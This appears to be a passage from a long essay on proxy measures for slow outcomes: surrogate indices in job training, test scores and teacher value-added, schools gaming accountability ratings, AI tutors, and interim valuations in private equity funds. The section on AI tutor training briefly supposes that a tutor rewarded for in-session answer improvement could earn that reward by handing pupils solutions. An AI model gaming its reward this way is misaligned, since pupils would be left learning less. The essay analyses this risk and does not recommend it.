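| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

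For earnings, the six-quarter index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, close to the true gain of $249. The average gain over those six quarters was $327. Two other ways of combining the same data gave about $280.

This result is impressive, since it would have saved seven and a half years. It is a little less so because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. The 11.7-point gain in those quarters, a sixth of the period, contributes about 2 of the 6.4 points, so the index had to predict only the other 4.4. The result also concerns the nine-year average, and the gain in the final 18 months was much smaller.

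Athey and colleagues used the long-term records to test two of the assumptions directly. Among people with the same background and the same employment in the first quarter, those in the programme still had an employment rate 5.2 percentage points higher over the nine years. One quarter of data therefore leaves out most of the programme's effect. Among people with the same employment in the first six quarters, the difference fell to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

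The comparability assumption failed its test. Employment over the nine years was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same six-quarter record and background, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The prediction was still accurate, probably because much of the gap affected both arms in Riverside equally and cancelled out. That might not happen in another programme. Athey and colleagues could only place the employment effect between −7.6 and 19.4 points without assuming comparability, and between −18.6 and 12.4 points without assuming surrogacy.

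An evaluator who cannot wait nine years can still partly check an index against results from earlier years. The World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, by the economist David McKenzie, describes an earlier version of the work and reports that the six-quarter index also tracked the experiment's results two, three and four years after people entered. There is little reason to trust an index at nine years if it fails at two. A match at four years is encouraging, but it cannot rule out benefits or harms that appear later.

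### Why the prediction has a smaller standard error

The index can estimate the programme's effect more precisely than the real nine-year outcome can. After the first six quarters, people fall ill, move away, have children or lose jobs when firms close. Most of these events have nothing to do with the programme, but they add noise to the nine-year comparison. The index replaces each person's actual outcome with the average outcome of people with the same early record, which removes that noise without removing any of the programme's effect, provided surrogacy holds.

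When the old dataset is large and the arms are about equal in size, the ratio of the two standard errors is roughly:

$$\frac{\text{SE}_{\text{index}}}{\text{SE}_{\text{direct}}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(\hat Y)}{\text{Var}(Y)}}$$

In the invented example with 1,000 people in each arm, a direct comparison of later employment has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a true gain of 3 points would usually go undetected. The index has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the same gain would be easy to detect.

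According to the abstract of *The Surrogate Index*, using six quarters of data reduces the standard error for Riverside by 35%, the same reduction that 2.4 times as many participants would give. The paper's detailed estimates imply a larger reduction, from 1.2 points to 0.6.

A small standard error does not make the index accurate. If training also builds skills worth 2 points, the index in the example still gives 3 points with a standard error of 0.7, and an analyst would confidently rule out the true value of 5. The formula also makes the index appear more precise when the early measures explain less, because Ŷ then varies less between people. In Riverside, the index based on a single quarter had the smallest standard error, 0.3 points, but its prediction of 1.1 points was the furthest from the truth.

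### Work first or skills first

Riverside became famous for having the largest effect on earnings of any county in the trial, which seemed to show that pushing people into jobs works better than teaching them skills. *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, by Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, compared the two approaches over a longer period. Work-first programmes did better than skills-first programmes in the early years, but this advantage later disappeared.

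This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because people were randomly assigned to enter GAIN or not within each county, but were not randomly assigned to work-first or skills-first counties. Participants and local job markets differed greatly between counties. Hotz and colleagues developed methods to adjust for such differences, but differences they could not observe may still have affected the result.

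The pattern is still plausible. People who spend their first year in a classroom have less time to work, so a skills-first programme starts with lower employment. If the skills are useful, some of the benefit comes after the classes end.

A manager rewarded on early employment would have chosen work first and scored well that year. At 18 months, the choice would also have seemed well supported by a randomised trial. Riverside's work-first participants did gain over the nine years. But it would have been a mistake to close the skills-first programmes for lagging on early employment, because that measure counts time in class as unemployment.

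Rewarding the manager for the share of participants with jobs, without a control group, would be worse. The easiest way to raise that share is to admit people who would have found work anyway. Riverside's trial prevented this by assigning people to the programme at random and using a control group to show what would have happened without it.

A surrogate index might not have corrected the manager's choice. It would have predicted that Riverside's early gain would fade, which is a large improvement on using raw early employment. But suppose, in the invented example, that a second programme leaves early employment at 40% and builds skills worth 4 points later. The index would predict no gain from that programme and a 3-point gain from the one that raises early employment to 50%, so the manager would pick the worse programme.

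It is unclear how far this happened in GAIN. Athey and colleagues conclude that a single index predicted well how long-term effects differed between counties. If so, perhaps the skills-first programmes' later gains were small, or were already visible in the records by the sixth quarter. Four counties are too few to establish whether an index is biased against either approach.

### Tests on other programmes

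One accurate prediction could be luck, so the method needs testing on many experiments with known long-term results. A team of economists tested it on nine randomised trials in development economics, chosen for their long duration and large samples. For each trial, they compared the true long-term effect with the effect a surrogate index would have predicted, varying the early measures, the prediction method and the dataset used to fit the index.

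The predictions were too low on average, whichever method the team used. They understated positive long-term effects by about 0.05 standard deviations, half the 0.1 used earlier as an example of an improvement worth detecting. The team attributes this to early measures that miss some of the programmes' effects and to errors in the prediction model. However, the index's standard errors averaged only 52% of those from the actual long-term results.

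Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the trial. Expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard error. With these two averages, the index has the lower expected squared error in trials of fewer than about 1,170 people, split equally between two arms. In a larger trial, waiting for the true outcome gives a more accurate answer, because the direct comparison gets more precise as the trial grows while the bias of the index stays the same. This calculation assumes that the bias is the same in every trial, and the case for the index is weaker if the bias varies. A decision that is needed now cannot wait for the true outcome, even if the trial is large.

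An index that predicted people's outcomes more accurately in the old data did not give a less biased estimate of the programme's true effect. Similarly, tumour disappearance predicted breast cancer patients' outcomes better than it predicted treatments' effects. The bias seemed smaller for simpler programmes, though the evidence is only suggestive. The team could not tell whether the bias grows with the length of the wait.

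Online companies can run far more tests. Researchers at Netflix compared predictions based on 14 days of data with actual results after 63 days, across 200 experiments with a total of 1,098 versions of the service. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, partly because agreement is easy when most changes have no detectable effect. The predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported launching.

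Netflix had an easier problem than a training programme does, because its early measures were the first readings of the outcome it wanted to predict, and the wait was nine weeks instead of nine years. The index still missed between a fifth and a third of the worthwhile changes. A company that runs hundreds of tests a year can tolerate these misses, but a government that tries one new programme in a decade may abandon a worthwhile one and never learn of the mistake.

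Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices that would list, for each kind of programme, the smallest set of early measures that has matched long-term results. If six quarters of employment and earnings data worked for many training programmes, evaluators could use them for the next one with some confidence. Chen and Ritzwoller report that researchers have already applied surrogate indices to free college tuition and to a system for monitoring agricultural services in Paraguay. But each entry can be added to the library only after at least one long trial has finished.

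### Programmes designed to raise the index

The library would record how early and late outcomes were related in past programmes. That relationship may no longer hold once people design programmes to score well on the index.

McKenzie gives an example based on his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Suppose that of every hundred women, 20 always work, 70 never do, and 10 work only while an employer receives a subsidy for them. In records from before the subsidy, only the women who always work are employed at 23, so everyone employed at 23 is also employed at 30. The subsidy raises employment at 23 from 20% to 30%, so an index fitted to those records predicts a lasting gain of 10 percentage points. The true lasting gain is zero, because the ten extra women stop working when the subsidy ends.

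The old records accurately described women who had found jobs without help, but the subsidy gave jobs to a different kind of woman. Surrogacy holds only if the way a person got an early job makes no difference to later outcomes. Someone who designs a programme around the index looks for the cheapest way to create early jobs, which is unlikely to be how people in the old records got theirs.

Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. People who click on informative advertisements are often interested in the product, so clicks predict purchases. An advertisement with a misleading headline attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying, but an index fitted to informative advertisements would still rate it highly.

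Nothing in the nine development trials points to this kind of failure. Their indices were usually too low, so the team suggested treating a prediction as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That makes sense when a programme has benefits that the early measures miss. But a programme designed to raise the index is more likely to produce early gains that don't last, in which case the prediction is too high.

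More measures make this harder. Time spent on a website helps separate interested customers from people who clicked by mistake. McKenzie would have more confidence in an index that included wages, hours, mental health and attitudes to future work, with some of them measured after the support has ended. In the Jordanian example, measuring employment once after the last subsidy payment would show that the extra jobs had disappeared. But if a manager's pay depended on that measurement, the manager could extend the subsidy until just after it.

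## Test scores in place of adult outcomes in schooling

Riverside's job training took nine years to judge, but a kindergarten teacher's work takes more than twenty, because most of what parents and governments want from schooling comes in adulthood: further study, good earnings and good health. A five-year-old may start college 13 years later, but her earnings are a poor guide to her career until her late twenties, and her health may take even longer to assess. Schools therefore rely on test scores, which are available within a year.

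Credit assignment is just as hard, because an adult's salary doesn't show which childhood influences helped. By the end of secondary school a pupil may have had thirty or forty teachers, and her parents, classmates and neighbourhood have also shaped how she turns out.

### Project STAR

In 1985 Tennessee began Project STAR, an experiment to find out whether young children learn more in small classes. Over four years, from kindergarten to third grade, it randomly assigned 11,571 pupils in 79 schools, and their teachers, to classes of about 15 or about 22 pupils. *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2010) linked 95% of the pupils to tax records and followed them to age 27.

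Children who scored one percentile point higher at the end of kindergarten earned $94 more a year at 27, after adjusting for their parents' circumstances. Like the link between tumour response and survival, this link doesn't show that raising a child's score raises her earnings. The experiment can test this because children were assigned to classes at random.

The evidence on whether small classes raised earnings was inconclusive. Small classes raised test scores by 4.8 percentile points and college attendance at age 20 by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 26.4%. If the higher scores had raised earnings at the usual rate, pupils from small classes would have earned $432 more a year. They earned $124 less, but with a standard error of $336, so the data are consistent with either the predicted gain or no gain.

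Chetty and colleagues got a clearer answer by comparing individual classrooms within the same school. They measured the quality of child i's class by how well her classmates did at the end of the year:

$$Q_i = \text{mean score of classmates} - \text{mean score of schoolmates in the same grade}$$

Both averages leave out the child's own score. Otherwise a bright child would raise her class's average and later earn more, which would look like an effect of the class. Since pupils joined classes at random, Q mostly reflects the teacher, the mix of classmates and shared events such as construction noise, but the method cannot separate these causes.

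A kindergarten class one standard deviation better than average raised scores by 6.3 percentile points at the end of the year. A year later the gain was 1.5 points, and by fourth grade it was no longer detectable. But at ages 25 to 27, pupils from the better class earned $483 more a year. Their kindergarten scores would have predicted a gain of $588, while their fourth-grade scores would have predicted only $40.

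Waiting longer for data made the prediction more accurate in Riverside, but in STAR an evaluator who waited until fourth grade would have predicted much less accurately than one who used the kindergarten scores. That evaluator would have concluded that a good kindergarten class makes no lasting difference.

One possible explanation is that good classes also teach children to try hard, show initiative and avoid disrupting lessons. Teachers rated some of the pupils on such behaviour in fourth and eighth grade, and those from better kindergarten classes still got higher ratings. These ratings predicted earnings well but later test scores poorly, which fits the pattern of test score gains that fade and are followed by higher adult earnings. However, only about 30% of the kindergarten entrants had ratings, and the improvement in fourth-grade behaviour predicts only $139 of the $483 earnings gain.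 Chetty and colleagues call the evidence far from definitive.

Test scores also miss much of what a good class does for earnings. Including effects that scores don't capture, a kindergarten class one standard deviation better than average raised earnings by $1,520 a year, or nearly 10%. The score-based measure of class quality explains about a fifth of the variation in these effects, a correlation of about 0.43, which would be respectable for a test in drug discovery. The true correlation is somewhat higher, because classmates' scores are a noisy measure of what a class did for them.

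### Teacher value-added

STAR observed each teacher with only one class, so it could not separate a good teacher from a good group of children. School districts have records of the same teachers over many years, and economists use them to estimate each teacher's value-added, which is the average gain in pupils' test scores after adjusting for differences between the pupils. A typical regression is:

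$$s_{it} = \beta s_{i,t-1} + \gamma^{\top} X_{it} + \mu_j + \theta_c + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here s is pupil i's score in year t, X contains characteristics such as family income, μ is the lasting effect of teacher j, θ is the effect of anything peculiar to that year's class, and ε is individual luck. Suppose a teacher's pupils score on average 0.2 standard deviations above what their earlier scores and backgrounds predict. If lasting differences between teachers and chance differences between classes are equally large, the best estimate of her value-added from that one class is half of this, or 0.1. With more years of data, chance differences average out and the estimate moves closer to the average amount by which her pupils exceed their predicted scores.

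Value-added models assign credit much as a value function does, with last year's score as the starting point. Fade-out makes this unfair to the next teacher. If a kindergarten teacher raises scores by six points and most of that gain would disappear the next year under any teacher, the first-grade teacher starts with high scores and is blamed when they fall.

*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) combined school and tax records for more than a million children. Pupils whose primary school teachers had high value-added were more likely to attend college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's combined lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, or $10,000 per child in a class of 25. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011),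 estimated that one year with a teacher whose value-added is one standard deviation higher raises earnings at age 28 by about 1%.

A 1% gain in earnings would be impossible to detect for one teacher at a time. In STAR, the standard deviation of earnings was about as large as the average, so a 1% gain is about 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that a teacher's former pupils earn 1% more than a known average would take about 78,000 pupils, or more than 3,000 years of teaching one class of 25 each year. Adult earnings can show whether value-added is a useful proxy across thousands of teachers, but they can't replace value-added for judging an individual teacher.

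The main objection is that schools don't assign pupils to teachers at random. Some parents ask for a particular teacher, and head teachers may give difficult children to teachers who handle them well. If earlier scores and family background don't capture these differences, a teacher gets credit or blame for the pupils she was given.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff tested whether the sorting of pupils among teachers biases value-added estimates by looking at how scores changed when teachers moved. If a teacher with high value-added leaves fifth grade and a weaker one replaces her, the average score of the whole grade should fall by a predictable amount. The comparison covers all the fifth-grade classes, so it doesn't matter how the school divides pupils among them. The economists found that scores changed about as predicted and concluded that sorting caused negligible bias.

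Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced their results with data from North Carolina but rejected the test. He found that when teachers moved, the pupils' preparation tended to change too. Adjusting for this, he estimated that the variance of the bias was perhaps 10% to 35% of the variance of teachers' true effects. If the bias is unrelated to the true effects, even noise-free value-added scores would correlate with them at only 0.86 to 0.95. Such scores would still be a good guide to teachers in general, but some teachers' scores would be seriously wrong. Rothstein also found that the estimated effects on adult outcomes depended on which pupil characteristics he adjusted for.

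In their reply to Rothstein, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) rejected all three of his criticisms, which concerned missing data, the test based on teacher moves and the adjustments for long-term effects. They argued that changes in teachers and in pupils' earlier scores can be linked mechanically. For example, a teacher who moves from fourth to fifth grade may have taught the same children the year before, so her value-added and their earlier scores are based partly on the same tests.

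The effect on adult earnings is the less certain part of the research, since no one has randomly assigned teachers with known value-added and then followed the pupils into work. STAR provides some independent support. Its researchers assumed that all improvements in scores raise earnings at the same rate, and predicted that a teacher one standard deviation better would raise earnings by 1.3% to 2.6%, not far from the 1% in the larger study. Both estimates are positive, but a school system should be cautious about dismissing a teacher based on her value-added alone.

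### Behaviour and attendance

If good classes improve behaviour as well as scores, a teacher's effect on behaviour should help predict what happens to her pupils later. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), the economist Kirabo Jackson tested this with ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina. He estimated each teacher's value-added separately for test scores and for a combination of absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils repeated the year.

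The two kinds of value-added were only weakly correlated, so many of the teachers who improved behaviour did not stand out on test scores. Effects on behaviour better predicted whether pupils finished high school. Using both measures more than doubled the variance in teachers' long-run effects that Jackson could predict, equivalent to raising the correlation by more than 40%. Sorting could bias these estimates too. The behaviour measures are also easy to manipulate, because teachers award the course grades and schools decide whom to suspend.

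### Early gains that reversed

Tennessee's state pre-kindergarten programme, which offers a year of schooling to four-year-olds from low-income families, also shows that early scores can mislead. In 2009 and 2010, some schools had more applicants than places and chose among the applicants at random, which allowed researchers at Vanderbilt University to follow about 3,000 children. At the end of the year, children who had attended scored higher than the others, who caught up during kindergarten.

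By third grade, the children who had won pre-kindergarten places were doing worse on state tests than those who had not. In *Effects of a Statewide Pre-Kindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior Through Sixth Grade* (2022), Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues reported that the gap was largest in sixth grade. The children who had won places also had more disciplinary problems, slightly worse attendance and more referrals to special education. The researchers could not establish why. Many of the other children had stayed at home or attended different childcare, so the study compared this programme with those alternatives, and its result does not apply to early education in general.

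At the end of the first year, the Tennessee pre-kindergarten programme and a good STAR classroom would both have looked successful. Test gains faded in both cases, but the STAR pupils later earned more and behaved better, while the pre-kindergarten children behaved worse. A behavioural measure in primary school might therefore have distinguished the two. It is too early to compare earnings, because the pre-kindergarten children will not reach 27 until the early 2030s.

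### What Texas schools did under pressure

The evidence so far relates scores to later outcomes across classes, teachers or programmes. Scores may be a worse guide to those outcomes once schools have to meet targets. In the 1990s Texas published a rating for every public high school, based partly on how many pupils passed a state exam. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) compared pupils in schools under different degrees of pressure and followed them to age 25.

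Pressure to raise test scores improved adult outcomes for pupils whose schools were at risk of the lowest rating. The schools raised these pupils' scores, and the pupils were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25.

Schools close to earning a higher rating instead placed more of their low-scoring pupils in special education, where they did not count towards the rating. Low-scoring pupils at these schools later completed less education and earned substantially less. Both groups of schools had the same exam and rating system, so whether the target helped depended on the easiest way for each school to reach it. A study of test scores alone would have missed the harm, because the pupils who suffered it no longer counted towards the rating.

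### AI tutors and unaided exams

Chatbots can now tutor pupils one to one at little cost, and the quickest measure of their success is how well pupils do while using them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani et al., 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a randomised experiment that tested this measure with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, a second used GPT Tutor, and a control group had only its usual materials. All three groups then took an exam without help.

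| | Practice, compared with control | Unaided exam, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

Students used GPT Base as a crutch and learned less. The guarded version also ran on GPT-4, but its instructions included input from teachers and, as Knowledge at Wharton describes, told it to give students hints instead of answers. These instructions removed most of the harm, but the large gain in practice scores did not carry over to the exam. A company that used practice scores to choose between GPT Base and no chatbot would have picked GPT Base, the option that taught less.

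The help students receive while the proxy is being measured is a bigger problem here than the delay, and an unaided test on the same day would have revealed it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. The AI group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, which was more common in the AI group, but nobody broke the rules in the second session.

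Ratings of essays written with AI were a worse guide to how well students could write alone. Students who had the chatbot do the writing got ratings 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but when they wrote alone a week later, they did no better than the control group. This is suggestive at most, because students chose how to use the chatbot and fewer than ten relied on it entirely for the writing.

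Other studies with delayed tests have had mixed results. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (Akgun and Toker, 2025), which had 123 participants, an early advantage from AI on factual questions had disappeared by the retention test. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks and found that lasting gains depended on how students practised afterwards.

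*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studied ordinary use of AI by comparing mathematics problems that AI can easily solve with problems that it can't. In supervised tests without AI, the odds of a correct answer on the first kind fell by 25% relative to the second over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Nobody randomised access to AI, so something else may have affected the two kinds of problem differently, but the decline fits the result for GPT Base.

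Long randomised trials are rare. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, note that 31 of 44 earlier studies of ChatGPT and learning lasted eight weeks or less. Their trial followed 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei through a five-month programming course. All the students had the same chatbot, which withheld answers until they had made an effort. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem for half the students, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

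The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written final exam with no devices allowed. Beginners gained 0.22, and students who already knew some programming gained almost nothing. The trial therefore supports adapting the order of problems, but it can't show whether the chatbot itself helped. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling. We can't tell from that conversion how long the gain will last, and in STAR most of the gain in scores disappeared within a year.

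Two British trials also had encouraging results. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils who revised for science exams with an AI platform scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. However, 31% of pupils missed the final test, and more of them were in the control group. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial of 165 pupils by Google and the education company Eedi, pupils tutored by a Google model did at least as well as those with human tutors. Human experts checked every message before it went out, so the trial doesn't show how the model performs alone.

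### What AI tutors are trained on

The Taipei algorithm estimates each student's current mastery, learning speed and highest attainable level. It updates these estimates from the student's attempts at each problem and from another model's assessment of how productively the student used the chatbot. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems and assigns the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted result. The final exam was used to evaluate the algorithm but not to train it.

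Other developers train the tutor's own words by reinforcement learning. *StudentSim* (2026) describes systems whose reward comes from a model that predicts whether a pupil will answer correctly, or from a general language model instructed to act as a pupil. *StudentSim* replaces these with a simulator trained on records of real learners. The reward is the improvement in the simulated pupil's answer after the tutor's guidance:

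$$r = \text{score}(\text{revised answer}) - \text{score}(\text{previous answer})$$

Expert raters judged the resulting tutor more accurate and better at guiding pupils than one trained with an instructed language model. But this reward measures improvement while the tutor is helping, and GPT Base also improved answers while it was helping. Unless the simulator accurately models how real pupils respond to being told the solution, a tutor could earn the reward by giving away so much of it that the pupil learns little.

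*Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) comes closest to training on later learning. Its tutor chooses exercises for learners' long-term benefit, using reinforcement learning and a theory of how people learn. The researchers evaluated it on a large dataset from a language-learning platform. None of these systems gets its reward from pupils' results in unaided exams months after it taught them, and none learns from what happens to those pupils as adults.

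An unaided quiz at the end of each lesson would be a practical reward. If each lesson lasted an hour, the 650 consecutive batches that DeepSeek-AI used would take 27 days, though each batch would need more than 8,000 lessons with real pupils. With a test one week later, the batches would take 12.5 years, and with an exam after five months, about 270 years. A surrogate index could replace the later exam, but only after someone had checked it by testing enough pupils months after their lessons.

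Few researchers are collecting such results. *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, measured only immediate gains. One reason it gives is that AI tutors can become outdated before a study of retention is published. This makes delayed results less useful for choosing a tutor, but knowing whether same-day unaided scores predict later learning could still help developers train later models.

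## Interim valuations in place of cash returned in private investment funds

A pension fund that invests in a venture capital fund in 2026 may have to wait until 2038 or later for the managers to sell the last company, but by about 2030 they will ask it to invest in their next fund. The pension fund then has to judge the managers largely on estimates of what their unsold companies are worth.

### From first investment to last sale

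A private fund is a partnership between managers, who choose the investments, and outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments, who supply most of the money. The investors promise a fixed sum, and the managers draw on it over the first five or six years. A venture fund buys minority stakes in young companies, while a buyout fund takes control of established ones, usually with borrowed money. These companies' shares rarely trade on an exchange, so investors get most of their cash only when the managers sell a company or list it on the stock market.

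Funds nominally last ten years but often run longer. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, studied 2,337 American funds using records from investors' own accounting systems. At the end of 2020, venture funds that had started in 2008 still had 31% of their value in unsold companies, and those from 2010 had 49%. For buyout funds of the same ages, the figures were 13% and 22%.

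A few companies usually produce most of a venture fund's return. In an invented example, a fund puts $4 million into each of 25 companies. Fifteen return nothing, nine return $6 million each and one returns $146 million. The fund doubles its investors' $100 million, but it would have lost almost half of that money without the one large success.

Managers earn an annual fee and a share of the profits, and they stay in business by raising a new fund every three to six years (Barber and Yasuda, 2015, *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*). Research cited in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (Brown, Gredil and Kaplan, 2016) suggests that managers can expect to earn about as much from later funds as from the current one. They therefore have a strong interest in how well the current fund appears to be doing four years in, whatever it eventually pays out.

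### Telling skill from luck

Suppose a manager beats the stock market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 10 points. Dividing the first number by the second gives an information ratio (IR) of 0.5. The t-statistic, which is the average gap divided by its standard error, grows with the square root of the number of years, Y. The time needed to reach a given t is therefore:

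$$Y = \left(\frac{t}{\text{IR}}\right)^2$$

Statisticians usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they rule out luck. That takes 16 years at a ratio of 0.5, about 44 years at 0.3 and 100 years at 0.2. These figures are optimistic, because a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of reaching 2 after 16 years. For the 80% chance of detection used in the earlier sample-size formula, that manager needs about 32 years, and one with a ratio of 0.3 needs about 90. About 23 of every 1,000 managers with no skill will also reach a t-statistic of 2.

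The formula also assumes a reliable result every year, which a private fund doesn't provide. Counting settled funds is more realistic. If a manager starts a fund every four years and each takes twelve years to settle, the first final result arrives in year 12, just as the fourth fund begins. By the end of a thirty-year career, the manager has started eight funds, and five have settled. To reach a t of 2 with five independent results, the manager's funds must beat similar funds by an average of 0.9 standard deviations, which is roughly the 81st percentile. The results are not fully independent, since neighbouring funds share market conditions and sometimes own the same companies.

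Counting individual companies helps less than one might expect because very large successes are rare. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI models pick company founders, reports a rate of 1.9% among new American start-ups, 3.2% among companies chosen by Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies, and 5.6% among those chosen by leading venture firms.

A manager who runs five funds, each with 25 companies, makes 125 investments. If the manager chose at random, they would expect two or three very large successes and have only a 3% chance of six or more. A manager as good as the leading firms would have six or more about 71% of the time, but one as good as Y Combinator only about 21% of the time. An investor could therefore recognise exceptional skill by the end of a career, but would usually miss skill that raised the success rate by two-thirds.

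### Returns before the cash arrives

Every quarter, managers report a net asset value, their estimate of what the fund's unsold companies are worth. In venture capital, the estimate often jumps when a company raises more money. Suppose a fund pays $2 million for 20% of a company, and two years later a new investor pays $5 million for newly issued shares that make up 10% of it. That price values the whole company at $50 million. The new shares dilute the fund's stake to 18%, so the fund now reports a holding worth $9 million, although it has received no cash and nobody has offered to buy its shares. The new investor may have paid partly for rights the fund lacks, such as getting its money back first if the company sells for a low price.

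Managers also report an internal rate of return (IRR), the annual rate r at which the cash flows C, with payments in counted as negative, balance out:

$$\sum_t \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t} = 0$$

While a fund is active, the internal rate of return (IRR) calculation treats its net asset value as a final cash payment. An optimistic valuation therefore affects the IRR most when the fund is young. Valuing a fund at 20% above cost gives an IRR of 9.5% after two years but only 1.8% after ten.

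The IRR can rise without investors making more money, even when it is calculated only from actual cash flows. For example, a fund buys two companies for $50 million each. It could sell the first for $100 million in year 2 or for $160 million in year 8. It sells the second for $100 million in year 8 either way. The amounts are in millions of dollars, from the investors' point of view.

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 8 | Cash back per dollar paid in | IRR |
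|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell both companies in year 8 | −100 | 0 | +260 | 2.6 | 12.7% |
| Sell one company in year 2 | −100 | +100 | +100 | 2.0 | 17.5% |
| Sell both in year 8, but buy them with a two-year loan | 0 | −110 | +260 | 2.4 | 15.4% |

The early sale raises the IRR by almost five percentage points. Cash in year 2 is worth more than the same amount in year 8, but investors who can earn only 5% a year on the early proceeds will have $234 million by year 8, compared with $260 million if the fund had waited. The loan costs investors $10 million in interest but still raises the IRR, because the calculation starts when they pay in, two years after the fund bought the companies.

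Cash back per dollar, known as the multiple, avoids this problem but ignores time altogether. Researchers often prefer the public market equivalent (PME), which compares the fund with a stock market index, M:

$$\text{PME} = \frac{\sum_t D_t / M_t}{\sum_t P_t / M_t}$$

Here D is the cash paid out to investors, P is the cash they paid in, and any remaining net asset value counts as a final payout. A PME of 1.2 means investors ended up with 20% more than if they had put the same sums into the index on the same dates. The PME reduces the benefit of changing the timing of cash flows, but for an active fund it still depends on the managers' valuations.

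### Raising money at the right moment

A stock market listing is the most visible success a venture firm can have. *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry* (Gompers, 1996) argued that young venture firms list companies too early to show investors a success before raising another fund. Among 433 listings, companies backed by young venture firms were younger than those backed by established ones, and the young firms had spent less time on the companies' boards. The listings tended to come just before or during the venture firm's next fundraising.

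Early listing also appeared to cost the young firms money. They held smaller stakes, and their companies' shares were more underpriced, rising further on the first day of trading. If a company sells two million new shares at $10 and they close at $13, its existing owners, including the venture fund, have in effect given the buyers $6 million.

The pattern has partly held up elsewhere. Hibara and Mathew (2004), in *Grandstanding and Venture Capital Firms in Newly Established IPO Markets*, examined 318 listings in Japan between 2000 and 2002. Companies whose main backer was a young venture firm listed at an average age of 12.3 years, compared with 21.6 for those whose main backer was an established one. Underpricing was again greater for the young firms, but their stakes were not smaller. Hibara and Mathew report that Barnes and McCarthy found earlier listings in Britain but no significant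 extra cost.

Young firms may have other reasons to sell early. Pinheiro (2008), in *Venture Capital and Underpricing*, points out that a venture firm can look after only a few companies at a time, so it may list one to make room for another. Such a firm would also tend to sell old companies around the time it raised money for new ones, so the timing in Gompers's data fits both explanations. Stock market listings are also a less common exit now. *Going public with IPOs and SPAC mergers* reports that they made up only about 10% of successful venture exits over roughly the past two decades.

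Interim valuations let managers look good without selling anything. Barber and Yasuda studied more than 800 funds raised between 1993 and 2009, ranking each against others that began in the same year. Managers whose current buyout fund was in the top quarter raised another fund at 5.7 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter, and for venture funds the ratio was 4.5. Current rank mattered most for small, young firms and those without a strong record.

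Barber and Yasuda found that a fund's rank tended to peak around the time its managers completed their fundraising, then fall. This could happen even if managers didn't exaggerate their valuations. If they value companies cautiously, selling a good one above its reported value raises the fund's rank, and that is a sensible time to ask for more money. The largest peaks were in funds that had already sold a lot. But firms with weak reputations and few sales also had peaks, followed by larger and more frequent write-downs. Barber and Yasuda take this as evidence that some of these firms inflated their valuations.

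Brown and colleagues studied 2,071 funds and reached a different conclusion. They agree that rank peaks during fundraising and that some managers of poor funds overstate values. However, those managers were less likely to raise another fund, which suggests that investors saw through much of the exaggeration. They cite a survey of more than 200 investors in which 30% made their own estimates of what unsold companies were worth. Managers of the best funds appeared to understate values. A good manager gains little by exaggerating and risks looking dishonest if a company later runs into trouble.

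Brown and colleagues disagree partly over method, arguing that tests like Barber and Yasuda's are unreliable because errors in measuring a fund's returns are linked to its past cash flows and to the market. In their own data, successful fundraisers continued to beat the market afterwards, though by less, and the fall in buyout returns came entirely from managers who never raised another fund. They attribute later write-offs partly to conflicts between investors in the old and new funds, who compete for the managers' attention.

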